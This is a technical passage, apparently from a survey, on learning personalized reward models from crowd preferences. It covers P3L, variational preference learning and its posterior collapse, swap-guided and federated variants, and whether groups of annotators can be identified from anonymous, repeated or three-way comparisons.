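LoRe and PAL need annotator identifiers because they fit a set of weights to each person's comparisons. In 2025, Luo and colleagues proposed decomposed reward models, an approach for language models that doesn't need identifiers. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) adapt this approach to robot control in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* and call their version P3L.

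Both methods start by representing each option as a list of numbers, φ. The option is a response for a language model and a stretch of movement for a robot. For every comparison, they subtract the rejected option's numbers from the chosen option's. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction vₖ becomes a reward function that scores an option by how far it lies in that direction, and a person's reward function is a weighted sum:

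r(option) = Σₖ wₖ (vₖ · φ(option))

Kalra and colleagues keep both the directions PCA finds and their opposites. PCA treats a direction and its opposite as equivalent, but they mean different things to people, since one might stand for faster driving and the other for slower.

Annotators' choices affect the directions only through the average difference. Reversing a choice flips the sign of its difference, which does not change the variation around zero, but standard PCA measures variation around the average. The directions otherwise depend on which options the annotators compared. If many comparisons set a long answer against a short one, length will be a leading direction even if nobody cares about it. The components are best understood as a list of ways options can differ, and the method learns what an individual wants mainly from that individual's own answers.

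To place a new user, P3L asks for a few comparisons and gives each direction a weight proportional to

exp(average of log σ(vₖ · (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected))))

Each direction's weight is proportional to the typical probability it gives to the user's choices. If that probability is 0.8 for one direction and 0.3 for another, the first gets 2.7 times the weight of the second, whether the user has answered five questions or fifty. In a mixture model, this ratio would grow with every answer.

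Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated robots, with simulated users who each had one particular goal. In a task where a robot arm had four possible targets, the anonymous version predicted 94% of users' held-out choices, compared with 55% for a pooled model. A version that used annotator identifiers to learn its representation of movements did no better, at 93%.

Identifiers mattered more in a simulated kitchen with four possible chores. Adding them raised prediction accuracy from 72% to 78%. But when the researchers trained robot controllers on the resulting rewards, adding identifiers raised the success rate at the user's preferred chore from 5% to 66%. A small difference in prediction accuracy can therefore accompany a much larger difference in behavior.

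### Variational preference learning

Variational preference learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, uses a more flexible model than a weighted sum or a distance. A neural network takes both a response and a user vector z and outputs a score, and the probability of a choice is

P(A chosen over B, given z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

The individual numbers in z have no preset meaning. A second network, the encoder, computes the vector from a handful of one person's comparisons. It outputs a normal distribution over vectors instead of a single one, and this distribution should be wide when the comparisons reveal little about the person. For language models, training works as follows:

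1. A pretrained language model turns every prompt and response into a list of numbers.
2. The encoder takes several comparisons by one annotator, typically eight, and outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the user vector.
3. The program draws a vector at random from this distribution.
4. The reward model uses the vector to score the two responses in another comparison by the same annotator.
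5. Both networks are adjusted to make the annotator's actual choice more probable.

Steps 2 and 4 must use the same person's comparisons, so VPL needs annotator identifiers or some other record of which comparisons came from the same person. If the comparisons in step 2 came from a random mix of people, the vector would contain nothing useful about the person in step 4.

The exact probability of someone's choices is an average over every possible user vector. This is the mixture likelihood again, with an integral in place of the sum over groups. The integral has no formula when the reward model is a neural network, so VPL maximizes a quantity called the evidence lower bound:

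E[log P(i's choices, given z)] − β KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution for annotator i, and E is an average over vectors drawn from q. The prior p is the distribution of vectors before any comparisons, often a standard normal distribution.

The first term is higher when the vectors help to predict the person's choices. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior and is zero when the two are identical. Without the penalty, the encoder could give each annotator their own narrow region of the space, and the reward model could memorize separate rewards for each region. The penalty makes the regions overlap, so that similar vectors lead to similar rewards and a new annotator's vector is likely to fall somewhere the reward model can handle.

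When β is 1, this bound is a continuous version of the inequality behind EM, with q in place of the weights over groups. EM calculates the best weights for each annotator, while VPL trains one encoder to approximate each annotator's best distribution. A new annotator then needs only a single pass through the encoder, with no further fitting. But the encoder may make poor use of extra information. Bose and colleagues found that VPL's accuracy on new users barely improved as those users answered more questions, while LoRe's rose steadily.

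The original language tests of VPL, from 2024, used simulated users that Poddar and colleagues built from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates each response on several qualities. In a test with two users, one always chose the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, VPL correctly predicted 74.8% of their choices, compared with 49.8% for a pooled model. When the test added a user who chose by instruction following and another who chose by truthfulness, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%.

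The design of the two-user test explains much of the gap. The researchers removed every pair on which the users agreed or either was indifferent, leaving only pairs on which the two users made opposite choices. A pooled model can't average more than 50% on such data. In principle, any one of the encoder's example comparisons was also enough to identify the user who made it. β was zero in the UltraFeedback runs, so these results don't test the penalty.

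VPL tolerated some mistakes. It still beat the pooled model when the researchers reversed a quarter of the choices given to its encoder. When they reversed half, which leaves no information about the user, the two models performed equally well.

Using the learned rewards to train a robot or a language model raises a problem of scale. If someone always picks the same option, a lead of 10 points fits that person's choices almost as well as a lead of 100. Different user vectors can therefore produce rewards of very different sizes, which makes it hard to train one system to serve them all. Poddar and colleagues replace the raw reward with the average probability that an option beats the alternatives, for that user:

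r′(A, z) = average over B of P(A chosen over B, given z)

The rescaled reward is a single person's Borda count and always lies between 0 and 1. Unlike a population's Borda count, it doesn't trade off one person's preferences against another's, but it still depends on which alternatives are included in the average. In simulated robot tasks, rescaled rewards led to better performance than raw ones.

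Because the encoder outputs a distribution, VPL can also choose which questions to ask a new user. An answer narrows the distribution only if different users would answer the question differently. The algorithm samples many small sets of questions, estimates how much the answers to each set would reduce the uncertainty about z, and asks the set with the largest expected reduction. In the simulated robot tasks, this matched the performance of random questions with half as many questions. Poddar and colleagues suggest using the technique with language models too, but they tested it only in robot control.

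### When the model ignores the user vector

The encoder can reduce the penalty in the second term of the objective to zero by outputting the prior for every annotator. The vector is then random noise, so the reward model learns to ignore it and becomes a pooled model. This failure, called posterior collapse, was already known from other models with the same structure.

A small calculation shows why it is a risk with few comparisons. Suppose β is 1 and one number in the user vector has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while its prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The penalty is 1.44. If knowing this number raises the probability of each of the person's choices from 50% to 60%, each choice adds log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, to the first term. Eight comparisons are needed to offset the penalty, so with fewer the model does better by leaving the number out.

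Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL collapses even when the penalty is tiny. They used penalty weights (β) between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, and one of the collapses with two user types happened at the smallest value. They suggest two causes. First, comparisons are noisy and hard to compress, so the vector is unreliable early in training and the reward model learns to ignore it. Second, the reward model receives the full prompt and response, which are enough to predict many choices without information about the annotator.

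Their results on a simple dataset fit the second explanation. In this dataset, two types of user disagree only about whether cats or dogs are better. VPL predicted 99.7% of choices with a 3-billion-parameter language model, but only 75% with a more capable 8-billion-parameter one.

To detect collapse, Kim and Kim count active units, which are the numbers in the user vector whose mean varies noticeably between users. On UltraFeedback data with four types of user, VPL had no active units at any of the three values of β, with either language model. With two types, about 90% of its units were active at the middle value, but its accuracy was almost the same as the pooled model's, which suggests that a user vector can vary between people without helping to predict their choices.

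Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning, is based on an imaginary opposite of each annotator. They swap the chosen and rejected responses in all of a person's comparisons and run the encoder again. In a collapsed model, the output hardly changes. In a working one, they observed that the mean of the user vector changes sign while its spread stays the same. They therefore add a loss that encourages this pattern:

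½[1 + cos(μ, μ′)] + η · ½[1 − cos(s, s′)]

Here μ is the mean vector, s is the list of log-variances, and the primes mark the values for the swapped comparisons. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The loss is therefore zero when swapping someone's choices exactly reverses the direction of the mean and doesn't change the direction of the log-variances. The constant η, which is 0.1 in the main experiments, sets how much the second part counts.

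The method has two other components. One, called a "flow", repeatedly shifts and rescales the user vector to turn the encoder's normal distribution into a more complex one. The flow also uses the swapped comparisons. Whatever changes sign under swapping controls the shift, and whatever stays the same controls the scale. The other component uses the user vector to amplify or dampen individual features of a response before the reward model scores it.

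The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly on the UltraFeedback data.

| User types | Language model | Pooled model | VPL | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 billion parameters | 62.3 | 62.4 | 63.3 |
| 2 | 8 billion parameters | 62.6 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| 4 | 3 billion parameters | 57.1 | 57.0 | 61.6 |
| 4 | 8 billion parameters | 57.4 | 57.1 | 62.2 |

The gain is about 1 point with two types and 4 to 5 points with four. The pooled model scores far above the 50% it got in Poddar and colleagues' two-user test, probably because this larger version of the data includes many pairs on which the types don't conflict. Personalized methods therefore have less room to improve on it. The gain was also smaller when each user provided only two to four comparisons. On the four-type data, swap-guided learning was then right 58.1% of the time and the pooled model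 56.9%.

The swap loss contributes less than the flow, even though the method is named after it. With the larger language model and four types, adding only the swap loss to VPL left accuracy at 57.2% with no active units. Adding only the flow gave 59.1%, and adding both gave 62.1%. But the flow and the third component also reached 62.1% without the swap loss. With the smaller model, removing the swap loss from the full method lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Swapping also helps inside the flow, since using a standard flow instead lowered accuracy by about 2 points on the four-type data.

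Other researchers have also had trouble with VPL. Kalra and colleagues saw it collapse in larger robot tasks. In Bose and colleagues' tests with simulated users, it sometimes had the opposite problem and overfit. In one setting, it correctly predicted 94% of choices by users in the training data but 84% of choices by new users, compared with 87% for the pooled model on new users.

### A federated version that moves back towards types

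Posterior collapse is an even greater risk in federated learning, because each device has only its own few comparisons to learn from. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim et al., 2026) adapts VPL to this setting. Each device sends the server its model updates and the average mean and variance of its user vectors.

Their first change is to the prior. Standard VPL pulls everyone's vector towards the same distribution. Koo and colleagues instead pull client i's vector towards a mixture of other clients' distributions:

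pᵢ(z) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ N(z; μⱼ, σⱼ²)

Each client learns its own weights wᵢⱼ, so it can rely on clients with similar preferences and disregard the rest. Gumbel-softmax computes these weights by adding random noise to each client's score and converting the results into weights that add up to 1. Gradient descent can adjust these weights, but it couldn't adjust a yes-or-no choice of one client at random. A temperature setting controls how close the weights come to picking a single client.

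The user vectors are still continuous at this point, but a second change moves them towards discrete types. The server sorts the clients into M clusters with k-means and assigns each cluster a prototype vector. An extra loss pulls each client's vector towards its cluster's prototype and keeps the prototypes at right angles to one another. This resembles hard assignment in a mixture model, except that members of a cluster can still have different vectors.

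In the experiments, half the clients had only comparisons about helpfulness and the other half had only comparisons about harmlessness. The researchers set M to 2, used the results to train a language model, and had GPT-4o compare its responses with those of a fixed baseline. With 100 clients and Gemma-2B as the language model, the new method won 60% of these comparisons on helpfulness and 92% on harmlessness. A plain federated version of VPL won 53% and 80%, and a federated version of DPO with one model for everyone won 41% and 75%. The advantage over plain VPL was larger for clients that took no part in training.

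The number of prototypes, M, matched the number of planted types, so the test doesn't show how the method would behave if a developer had to guess M. Koo and colleagues leave richer sets of preferences to future work. In populations of ten clients with splits as uneven as 80/20, their method beat FedBiscuit, which trains a single shared preference model, by at least 17 points on helpfulness and 12 on harmlessness.

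It is less clear how much of the gain comes from knowing the client. In the published equations, the user vector adds an amount to each option's score regardless of what the responses contain. A vector that stayed the same across a client's comparisons could therefore favor the first or the second option, but not the more harmless one. During training, however, the encoder computes a new vector from each comparison using information about which response won, so the vector may encode the answer to that comparison as well as the client's lasting preferences.

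### Finding groups in a continuous space

A continuous model doesn't output groups, but researchers often look for them afterwards. They run a clustering algorithm such as k-means on the user vectors, or plot the vectors in two dimensions and look for separate clusters of points. User vectors can have hundreds of dimensions, so plotting them requires a method such as t-SNE or UMAP to reduce them to two.

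Poddar and colleagues plotted VPL's vectors for the helpfulness and honesty users this way and found a cluster for each type. Kim and Kim plotted VPL's vectors for the same two types and found a single cloud, although their own method separated the types. The two studies used different language models, amounts of data and values of β, any of which could explain the discrepancy. Clusters in a plot therefore depend on the trained model as well as the people it represents.

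The simulated data in these studies also contained clusters by design. Every simulated user followed one of two or four fixed rules, with no individual variation, so a good encoder had to produce two or four clusters. Finding them shows that the encoder works, but it doesn't show whether real annotators form clusters.

Simulations with a seemingly continuous range of tastes can still contain hidden types. Bose and colleagues drew each user's weights on the ten reward models from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random weights that add up to 1. Its parameter α determines how evenly the weights are spread. The sum of the squared weights measures how concentrated they are, and ranges from 0.1 if all ten reward models have equal weight to 1 if one has all the weight. Its expected value is 0.99 for the population they call "very diverse" (α = 0.001) and still 0.55 for the one they call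 "near uniform" (α = 0.1). Even in the most blended population, then, a typical user depends mainly on one or two reward models, and a plot of these users could easily show clumps.

Training can create clusters too. A loss that pulls vectors towards two prototypes will tend to produce two clusters, so the clear separation in Koo and colleagues' plots is partly a result of their method. Clusters may also come from the questions people answered, because an encoder computes the vector from the text of the comparisons as well as from the choices. People who judged mostly coding questions might end up together even if they have nothing else in common.

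K-means always returns the number of clusters the user specifies. Suppose annotators' preference for longer responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no groups. K-means with two clusters will split them at 0.5 and account for 75% of the variance, which looks impressive. But it will put an annotator at 0.49 in the same cluster as one at 0.01 and in a different cluster from one at 0.51.

Plots made with t-SNE or UMAP can mislead in a similar way. Both methods are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbors, and they give much less priority to larger distances. They can break a continuous cloud into separate islands, and the size of the islands and the gaps between them may mean little. The plot can also change with the program's settings and random starting point. Coloring the points by type makes it easy to see whether known types are separate, but real annotators have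 no known types.

Distances between user vectors don't reliably show how much annotators' preferences differ, because the reward model can make nearly the same predictions from two distant vectors and very different predictions from two nearby ones. It is safer to cluster the model's predictions for each annotator on a common set of response pairs. Researchers can then run the same procedure on simulated annotators whose tastes vary smoothly. If it finds equally convincing groups there, the groups in the real data are not evidence of distinct types of annotator.

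## What can the data reveal about groups, even in unlimited quantity?

More data corrects some sorting errors, such as putting someone who has made only five comparisons in the wrong group. Other errors remain however much data there is, because two different populations can produce exactly the same distribution of choices. A model is identifiable if only one set of parameter values could have produced any given distribution of the data. To check this, a researcher assumes that there are enough comparisons to know every choice probability exactly, and works out whether those probabilities determine the groups.

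Every mixture model fails this check in one harmless way, because swapping the names "group 1" and "group 2", along with their reward functions and population shares, changes no probability. Statisticians call this label switching. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) follows the usual convention of treating solutions that differ only in their labels as the same. The serious failures depend on how many choices the data links to each person and how many options each choice offers.

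### One two-way comparison per person

When comparisons are anonymous, nothing links two comparisons made by the same person, so the data is equivalent to one comparison per person. Chidambaram and colleagues analyze this case with a simple reward model. Each response has known features, such as relevance, informativeness and style, and each annotator has weights β for how much they care about each feature. An annotator's score for a response is the weighted sum of its features. If x is the difference in features between two responses, the annotator picks the first with probability σ(β·x).

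Suppose half the annotators have weights β and the other half have exactly opposite weights, −β. If the first half picks a response 90% of the time, the second half picks it 10% of the time, and the overall share is 50%. The overall share is 50% on every other pair too, whatever β is. A population split over length therefore produces the same data as one split over humor, or one in which nobody cares about either.

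This is an extreme case of a more general problem. The logistic function minus one half is an odd function, meaning that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output:

σ(−t) − ½ = −(σ(t) − ½)

The share of annotators who pick the first response is

P = ½ + average over annotators of [σ(β·x) − ½]

so two annotators with opposite weights contribute equal and opposite amounts to the average. Imagine matching each annotator with someone who has exactly opposite weights, until no more matches are possible. Each matched pair contributes zero on every comparison. Indifferent annotators, whose weights are all zero, also contribute nothing. The choice probabilities therefore depend only on the people who remain unmatched. In terms of the distribution of weights f(β), the symmetric part, ½[f(β) + f(−β)], leaves no trace in the data. Only the other part, ½[f(β) − f(−β)], affects it.

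For example, take a divided population in which 70% have weights β and 30% have weights −β. Matching opposites leaves 40% with weights β. Now take a partly indifferent population in which 40% have weights β and 60% have no preference. The same 40% remain. On a pair that β-annotators judge one way 90% of the time, the shares are

- divided population: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66
- partly indifferent population: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66

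The two populations also match on every other pair. The indifferent 60% could instead be 30% who love jokes and 30% who hate them, or any other balanced mix. Without further assumptions, these data can't show how many groups there are, how large they are or what they disagree about.

How much remains uncertain depends on how many annotators have an opposite, meaning someone with reversed preferences. Suppose 70% of annotators care only about length and 30% care only about humor, and everyone within a group prefers the same direction. Then annotators without an opposite make up the whole population, so there can be no other groups. In that case, even anonymous two-way comparisons determine both groups if rewards are linear in known features and the pairs cover a continuous range of differences.

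When tastes vary continuously, some people usually have opposites, whose preferences are equally strong but reversed. Suppose the weight people put on length follows a normal distribution with a mean one standard deviation above zero. About 16% of people dislike length, and each of them has an opposite who likes it, so about 32% of the population can be matched. Replacing that 32% with any other balanced crowd would leave every choice probability unchanged.

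Matching preserves the average weights because opposite weights add up to zero, so the average is 0.4β in both the divided and the partly indifferent population. In principle, a researcher could estimate this average from pairs of nearly identical responses, for which the choice probability is close to one half plus a quarter of the average score difference. This works only if rewards are linear and the data contains such pairs. In general, anonymous comparisons may not even reveal which responses have the highest average scores.

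### Asking the same person twice

A second answer from each person distinguishes the two populations. In the divided one, each person gives the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. In the partly indifferent one, the average probability is 0.4 × 0.82 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 62.8%.

A second answer from each person also lets us detect a third possibility, that everyone has weights β but clicks at random 60% of the time. One answer per person again gives 66%, but each person's two answers are no more correlated than answers from two different people.

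| Population | Share choosing the favored response | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% β, 30% −β | 66% | 82.0% |
| 40% β, 60% indifferent | 66% | 62.8% |
| Everyone β, with 60% random clicks | 66% | 55.1% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove general results of this kind without assuming a Bradley–Terry model or any particular number of groups. They code the two possible answers to a question as +1 and −1 and define three quantities:

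- The average preference, μ, is the average answer across the population. A 66% share corresponds to 0.66 − 0.34, or 0.32.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance between annotators in their own long-run average answers. It is zero if everyone has the same average answer, however erratic each person is.
- The no-preference share, α, is the probability that an annotator's real response is neither option, for example because the two are tied or can't be compared.

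Many annotation tools force annotators to choose between the two responses. Saravanan and colleagues assume that annotators without a preference then flip a fair coin. Under this assumption, anonymous forced choices determine μ but barely constrain α and τ. All values of α and τ that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ² fit the data equally well. If 66% of choices favor one response, for example, persistent disagreement τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.90.

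When choices split evenly, annotators could all be alike but inconsistent, form two equal groups with fixed, opposing preferences, or have no preference at all. A developer might want to average out the inconsistency in the first case, personalize the model in the second, and ask a better question in the third. If two populations produce the same anonymous choices, any test to distinguish them will be wrong at least half the time for one of them, however much data it uses.

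Asking the same person the same question twice determines τ, which equals the covariance between the two answers. It is also twice the difference between the rate at which two different people disagree and the rate at which one person's two answers disagree. In all three populations in the table, two different people disagree 44.9% of the time. In the divided population, one person's answers disagree 18% of the time, so the difference is 26.9 percentage points and τ is 0.54. In the partly indifferent population, the difference is 7.7 points and τ is 0.15. With random clicking, the difference and τ are both zero.

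Repeating questions can't determine α, because someone with no preference and someone who wavers both give inconsistent answers. Letting annotators abstain does determine α, but gives no information about persistent disagreement. A developer who wants all three quantities therefore needs both repeated questions and abstentions. Saravanan and colleagues illustrate this with simulations built from the constructions in their proofs, which check the mathematics but not whether real annotators behave this way.

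Real annotators may break two of the assumptions. If someone remembers their first answer and repeats it to be consistent, a whim will look like a lasting preference. Using two different prompts that test the same taste would reduce this problem, but the covariance between the answers only captures disagreement common to both prompts. People without a preference may also have habits, such as picking the longer or the first response, instead of choosing either with equal probability. Forced choices then confound the average preference with the share of people who have no preference.

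Even an exact value of τ doesn't show whether annotators form groups. Suppose that on some question half the annotators pick response A 79% of the time and the other half pick it 21% of the time. In another population, annotators' rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with no groups. In both populations, choices split evenly overall and annotators repeat their first answer two thirds of the time. A third answer from each annotator doesn't help, since all three match with probability 50% in either case. With four answers, all of them match with probability 38.9% with two groups and 40.0% with the even spread. In general, k answers from each annotator to one question determine only the first k moments of the distribution of choice rates (the average rate, the average squared rate and so on).

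Answers to different questions can do more if the same groups account for all of them, as Lazarsfeld's model of the soldiers assumed.

With enough comparisons per person, groups become unnecessary. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that each of someone's choice probabilities p gives a linear equation for their weights:

β·x = log[p / (1 − p)]

With d features, d sufficiently different comparisons determine β exactly. However, solving for β requires the person's choice probability on each pair, which a single answer doesn't provide, and reward models can use thousands of features. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore consider this approach unrealistic for rich reward models.

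### Choosing among three responses

Another solution is to ask each person only one question but offer three responses instead of two. Chidambaram and colleagues take this idea from economics, where researchers use the same kind of model to study how consumers choose between products. *The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012) proved that such choices can determine the full distribution of weights, without assumptions about its shape or the number of groups.

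The Bradley–Terry model extends to three options by making each option's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose β-annotators favor length, and for them these exponentials are 9 for a long answer, 3 for a medium one and 1 for a short one. They pick long over short 90% of the time, long over medium 75% of the time and medium over short 75% of the time. Offered all three, they pick the long answer with probability 9/13, the medium one with 3/13 and the short one with 1/13. Annotators with weights −β reverse the figures for long and short, and indifferent annotators pick each answer a third of the time.

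The divided and partly indifferent populations still give identical results on every pair of these answers. But their choices among all three differ:

| Population | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% β, 30% −β | 51% | 23% | 26% |
| 40% β, 60% indifferent | 48% | 29% | 23% |

The medium answer separates them. Annotators with strong tastes in either direction tend to avoid it, so opposite annotators no longer cancel out.

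To see why this works in general, suppose two of the responses have identical features and the third differs from them by x. The probability of picking the third is

exp(β·x) / (exp(β·x) + 2) = σ(β·x − log 2)

An indifferent annotator now picks the third response a third of the time instead of half, and the logistic curve isn't symmetric around one third. Raising the third response's score by 1 point increases its probability from 33% to 58%, while lowering it by 1 point reduces the probability to 16%. Two annotators with these opposite preferences therefore pick it 37% of the time on average, not 33%. The slope of the population's curve at x = 0 gives the average weight, the curvature there gives the average squared weight, and higher derivatives give the higher moments.

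Besides rewards that are linear in known features, and choices that follow this formula, the theorem has four conditions:

- Each choice offers at least three options.
- The moments of the weights are finite and don't grow too quickly, so that they determine the distribution. Formally, if mₗ is the average of ‖β‖ˡ, the sum of mₗ^(−1/l) over all l ≥ 1 must be infinite (the Carleman condition). Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy it, and so does any finite set of groups.
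- The features of every option vary continuously in all directions within some region around zero. The region can be small, so the data doesn't need extreme differences.
- Annotators' weights are independent of the features of the options they see. This extends EM-DPO's assumption about prompts to the responses as well.

The formula for three-way choices may be the weakest part. It implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* mentions a well-known objection, the "red bus–blue bus problem". Suppose a commuter has no preference between driving and taking a red bus. If a blue bus with identical service is added, the formula predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time, but they have no reason to drive less than before. Annotators might likewise treat two nearly identical responses as one option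 and pick the different one half the time. The asymmetry that reveals the spread of weights in the calculation above would then disappear.

Offering three options also doesn't distinguish careless annotators from indifferent ones. If everyone has weights β but clicks at random 60% of the time, their choices among the long, medium and short answers are 48%, 29% and 23%, the same as in the partly indifferent population. A researcher who assumed that everyone follows the formula would conclude that 60% of annotators are indifferent, when they all have the same preference. Linking two answers per person would expose the mistake.

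Identifiability also doesn't guarantee that estimates improve quickly as data accumulates. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) proves that, when weights vary continuously, the conditions of Fox and colleagues identify the distribution's cumulative probabilities and quantiles only "irregularly". Estimates of these quantities, which include the share of annotators who dislike long answers, therefore can't improve at the usual rate, in which four times as much data halves the error.

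Chidambaram and colleagues tested the three-option idea on simulated annotators with EM-DPO, their expectation-maximization algorithm. They used 990 short phrases about personality, such as "act wild and crazy", each with a score of −1, 0 or +1 on one of five traits. One group, 30% of the annotators, favored openness and extraversion and disliked neuroticism. A second group, also 30%, had the opposite preferences, and the remaining 40% favored conscientiousness and agreeableness. Each annotator made one choice, from either two or three phrases.

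The table shows how often the trained models correctly predicted each type's choices. For EM-DPO, which trains several models, the figure is from the model that best suits each type.

| Training method | First type | Opposite type | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One pooled model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
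| One model per type, with types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

With two options, accuracy on the two opposed types was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Picking the best of several models tends to push accuracy slightly above 50% even if the models have learned nothing. Adding a third option raised accuracy by 6.9 points for the first type and 3.4 for its opposite, but lowered it by 1.7 for the third type. The pooled model did better on the third type than either version of EM-DPO. That fits the theory, because the opposed types cancel out in two-way comparisons and leave only the third type's preferences to learn.

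The experimental evidence is weaker than the theorem. The training settings list 256 evaluation examples. If each accuracy is based on that many, its standard error is about 3 points, so the loss for the third type and the smaller of the two gains could be due to chance. A choice from three phrases also gives more information than a choice from two, which could help even if identifiability weren't an issue. For the two opposed groups, the three-option version remained 18 to 19 points behind the models trained on known types.

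### Groups and fixed lists of items

Statisticians have studied similar questions for fixed lists of items, such as films or election candidates. These items have no features, so each group has its own score for each item. Some of the results seem to contradict the β and −β example.

Zhao and colleagues studied full rankings under the Plackett–Luce model. In this model, a person chooses a favorite from all the items, then a favorite from the rest, and so on, and each choice follows the same formula as for three-way choices. They proved that a mixture of k groups is not identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer items, because at least two different sets of groups produce the same distribution of rankings. Two groups are always identifiable from full rankings of four or more items.

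Zhao and colleagues use this result to question a published analysis of an Irish election. Gormley and Murphy had fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates, but identifying four blocs requires at least eight candidates. A different set of blocs might therefore have fitted the votes exactly as well. Zhao and colleagues show that Gormley and Murphy needed to rule this out, but not that such a set exists for those votes.

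A full ranking links several decisions by one person. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, consider the harder case in which the only data is anonymous two-way comparisons. Recovering the groups requires at least as many choice probabilities as unknowns. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 choice probabilities. With two groups there are 2n − 1 unknowns, made up of n − 1 score differences for each group and one population share. Four items are too few because they give 6 probabilities for 7 unknowns. Five items meet the condition, with 10 probabilities for 9 unknowns.

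Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-group Bradley–Terry mixture with five or more items is "generically" identifiable, meaning that the choice probabilities determine the groups for all parameter values except a set of measure zero. Scores and shares drawn at random from a continuous distribution would have zero probability of falling in that set. The proof expresses the problem as a system of polynomial equations. They used computer algebra to check that one five-item example had only the true solution and its label-switched copy, then used a theorem from algebraic geometry to extend the result to almost all other cases.

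The divided population is in the exceptional set. One group's score differences are the exact negatives of the other's, so a single list of n − 1 differences and one population share describe both groups. With five items, these populations form a 5-dimensional surface in a 9-dimensional space, which has measure zero. And every such population has a double. If a share p of annotators (more than half) scores the first item d points above the second, and everyone else scores it d points below, then

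p σ(d) + (1 − p) σ(−d) = (2p − 1) σ(d) + (2 − 2p) × ½

The right-hand side describes a population in which a share 2p − 1 has the majority's preferences and the rest are indifferent. With p = 0.7, the shares are 40% and 60%, as in the example. Both sides are two-group Bradley–Terry mixtures, so no amount of anonymous two-way data can distinguish them.

When the opposed groups are the same size, the data can't even reveal what they disagree about. Zhang and colleagues compare two cases. In the first, one group likes both item 1 and item 2, and the other dislikes both. In the second, one group likes item 1 and dislikes item 2, and the other has the reverse preferences. All the choice probabilities are 50% in both cases, so the data can't show whether people who like item 1 also like item 2 or dislike it.

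Zhang and colleagues argue that practitioners can reasonably assume that such cases don't occur. Exact opposites are unlikely, but near-opposites are not. Choice probabilities change smoothly with the scores, so for a population close to the exceptional set, a very different population would produce almost the same data. Telling the two apart may take an impractical number of comparisons. Developers also have the most reason to look for sharply opposed groups.

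The theorem is also hard to apply to chatbot data. It requires many comparisons of every pair from the same list of items, while a preference dataset often contains just one pair of responses per prompt. If each of the two groups has its own score difference on each of N prompts, there are 2N + 1 unknowns but only N choice probabilities. Identifying the groups therefore requires a reward model with some assumed connection between prompts, for example that an annotator who likes brevity in one answer likes it in others.

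The three-option result depends on continuous features and does not fully carry over to fixed lists of items. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, Zhao and Xia (2019) proved that choices from sets of up to three items do not identify every two-group mixture. Adding choices from sets of four does, provided that the list has at least four items. This is consistent with the proof by Fox and colleagues, which relies on small, continuous changes in the options' features that a fixed list doesn't have. The failures with three options are also rare. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for lists of at least four items, three-way choices identify two groups except on a set of measure zero.

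### What assumptions can recover without identifiers

Stronger assumptions can make up for some missing information. Suppose a researcher with anonymous two-way comparisons assumes that the weight on length is normally distributed. If the average weight isn't zero, the comparisons determine both the average and the spread, because only one normal distribution produces the observed curve. In the earlier example, this assumption determines what the matched 32% of the population looks like. If the assumption is wrong, the estimated spread may be wrong too, even if the model fits every comparison perfectly.

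Dumoulin and colleagues relied on such assumptions when they separated the iced-coffee drinker from the hot-coffee drinker without identifiers. In their simulation, the iced-coffee drinker made 40% of the choices and the hot-coffee drinker made 60%. Each choice was between two coffees at random temperatures, and each drinker scored a coffee by the logarithm of a bell-shaped curve centered on their favorite temperature.

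These two drinkers disagree, but they are not exact opposites. The exact opposite of someone who loves one cold temperature would hate it and prefer both extremes, while the hot-coffee drinker also dislikes extremes. When both coffees are hotter than either drinker likes, both choose the cooler one, so its overall share is close to 100%. When each coffee suits a different drinker, the hotter one's share is close to 60%. A mixture of two Bradley–Terry models can reproduce this pattern, but a single model can't.

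The simulation also made recovery easier because the options varied along a single dimension, both drinkers followed the assumed choice rule exactly, and the number of drinkers, which the method requires as an input, was known. The space of possible sentences is far larger. Still, the method could have failed on the sentence-length data because of too little data or poor optimization, so its failure doesn't show that those groups were unidentifiable. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest using annotator identifiers where possible, or traits such as age and location if these are known to predict preferences.

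Even the successful separation doesn't show that there were two people. One person who wants hot coffee 60% of the time and iced coffee 40% of the time would produce the same anonymous data. The method found two patterns of choice, but only a record of who made each choice could show whether they came from two people or from one person whose preference varies.

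## How many annotators, comparisons and groups can the data support?

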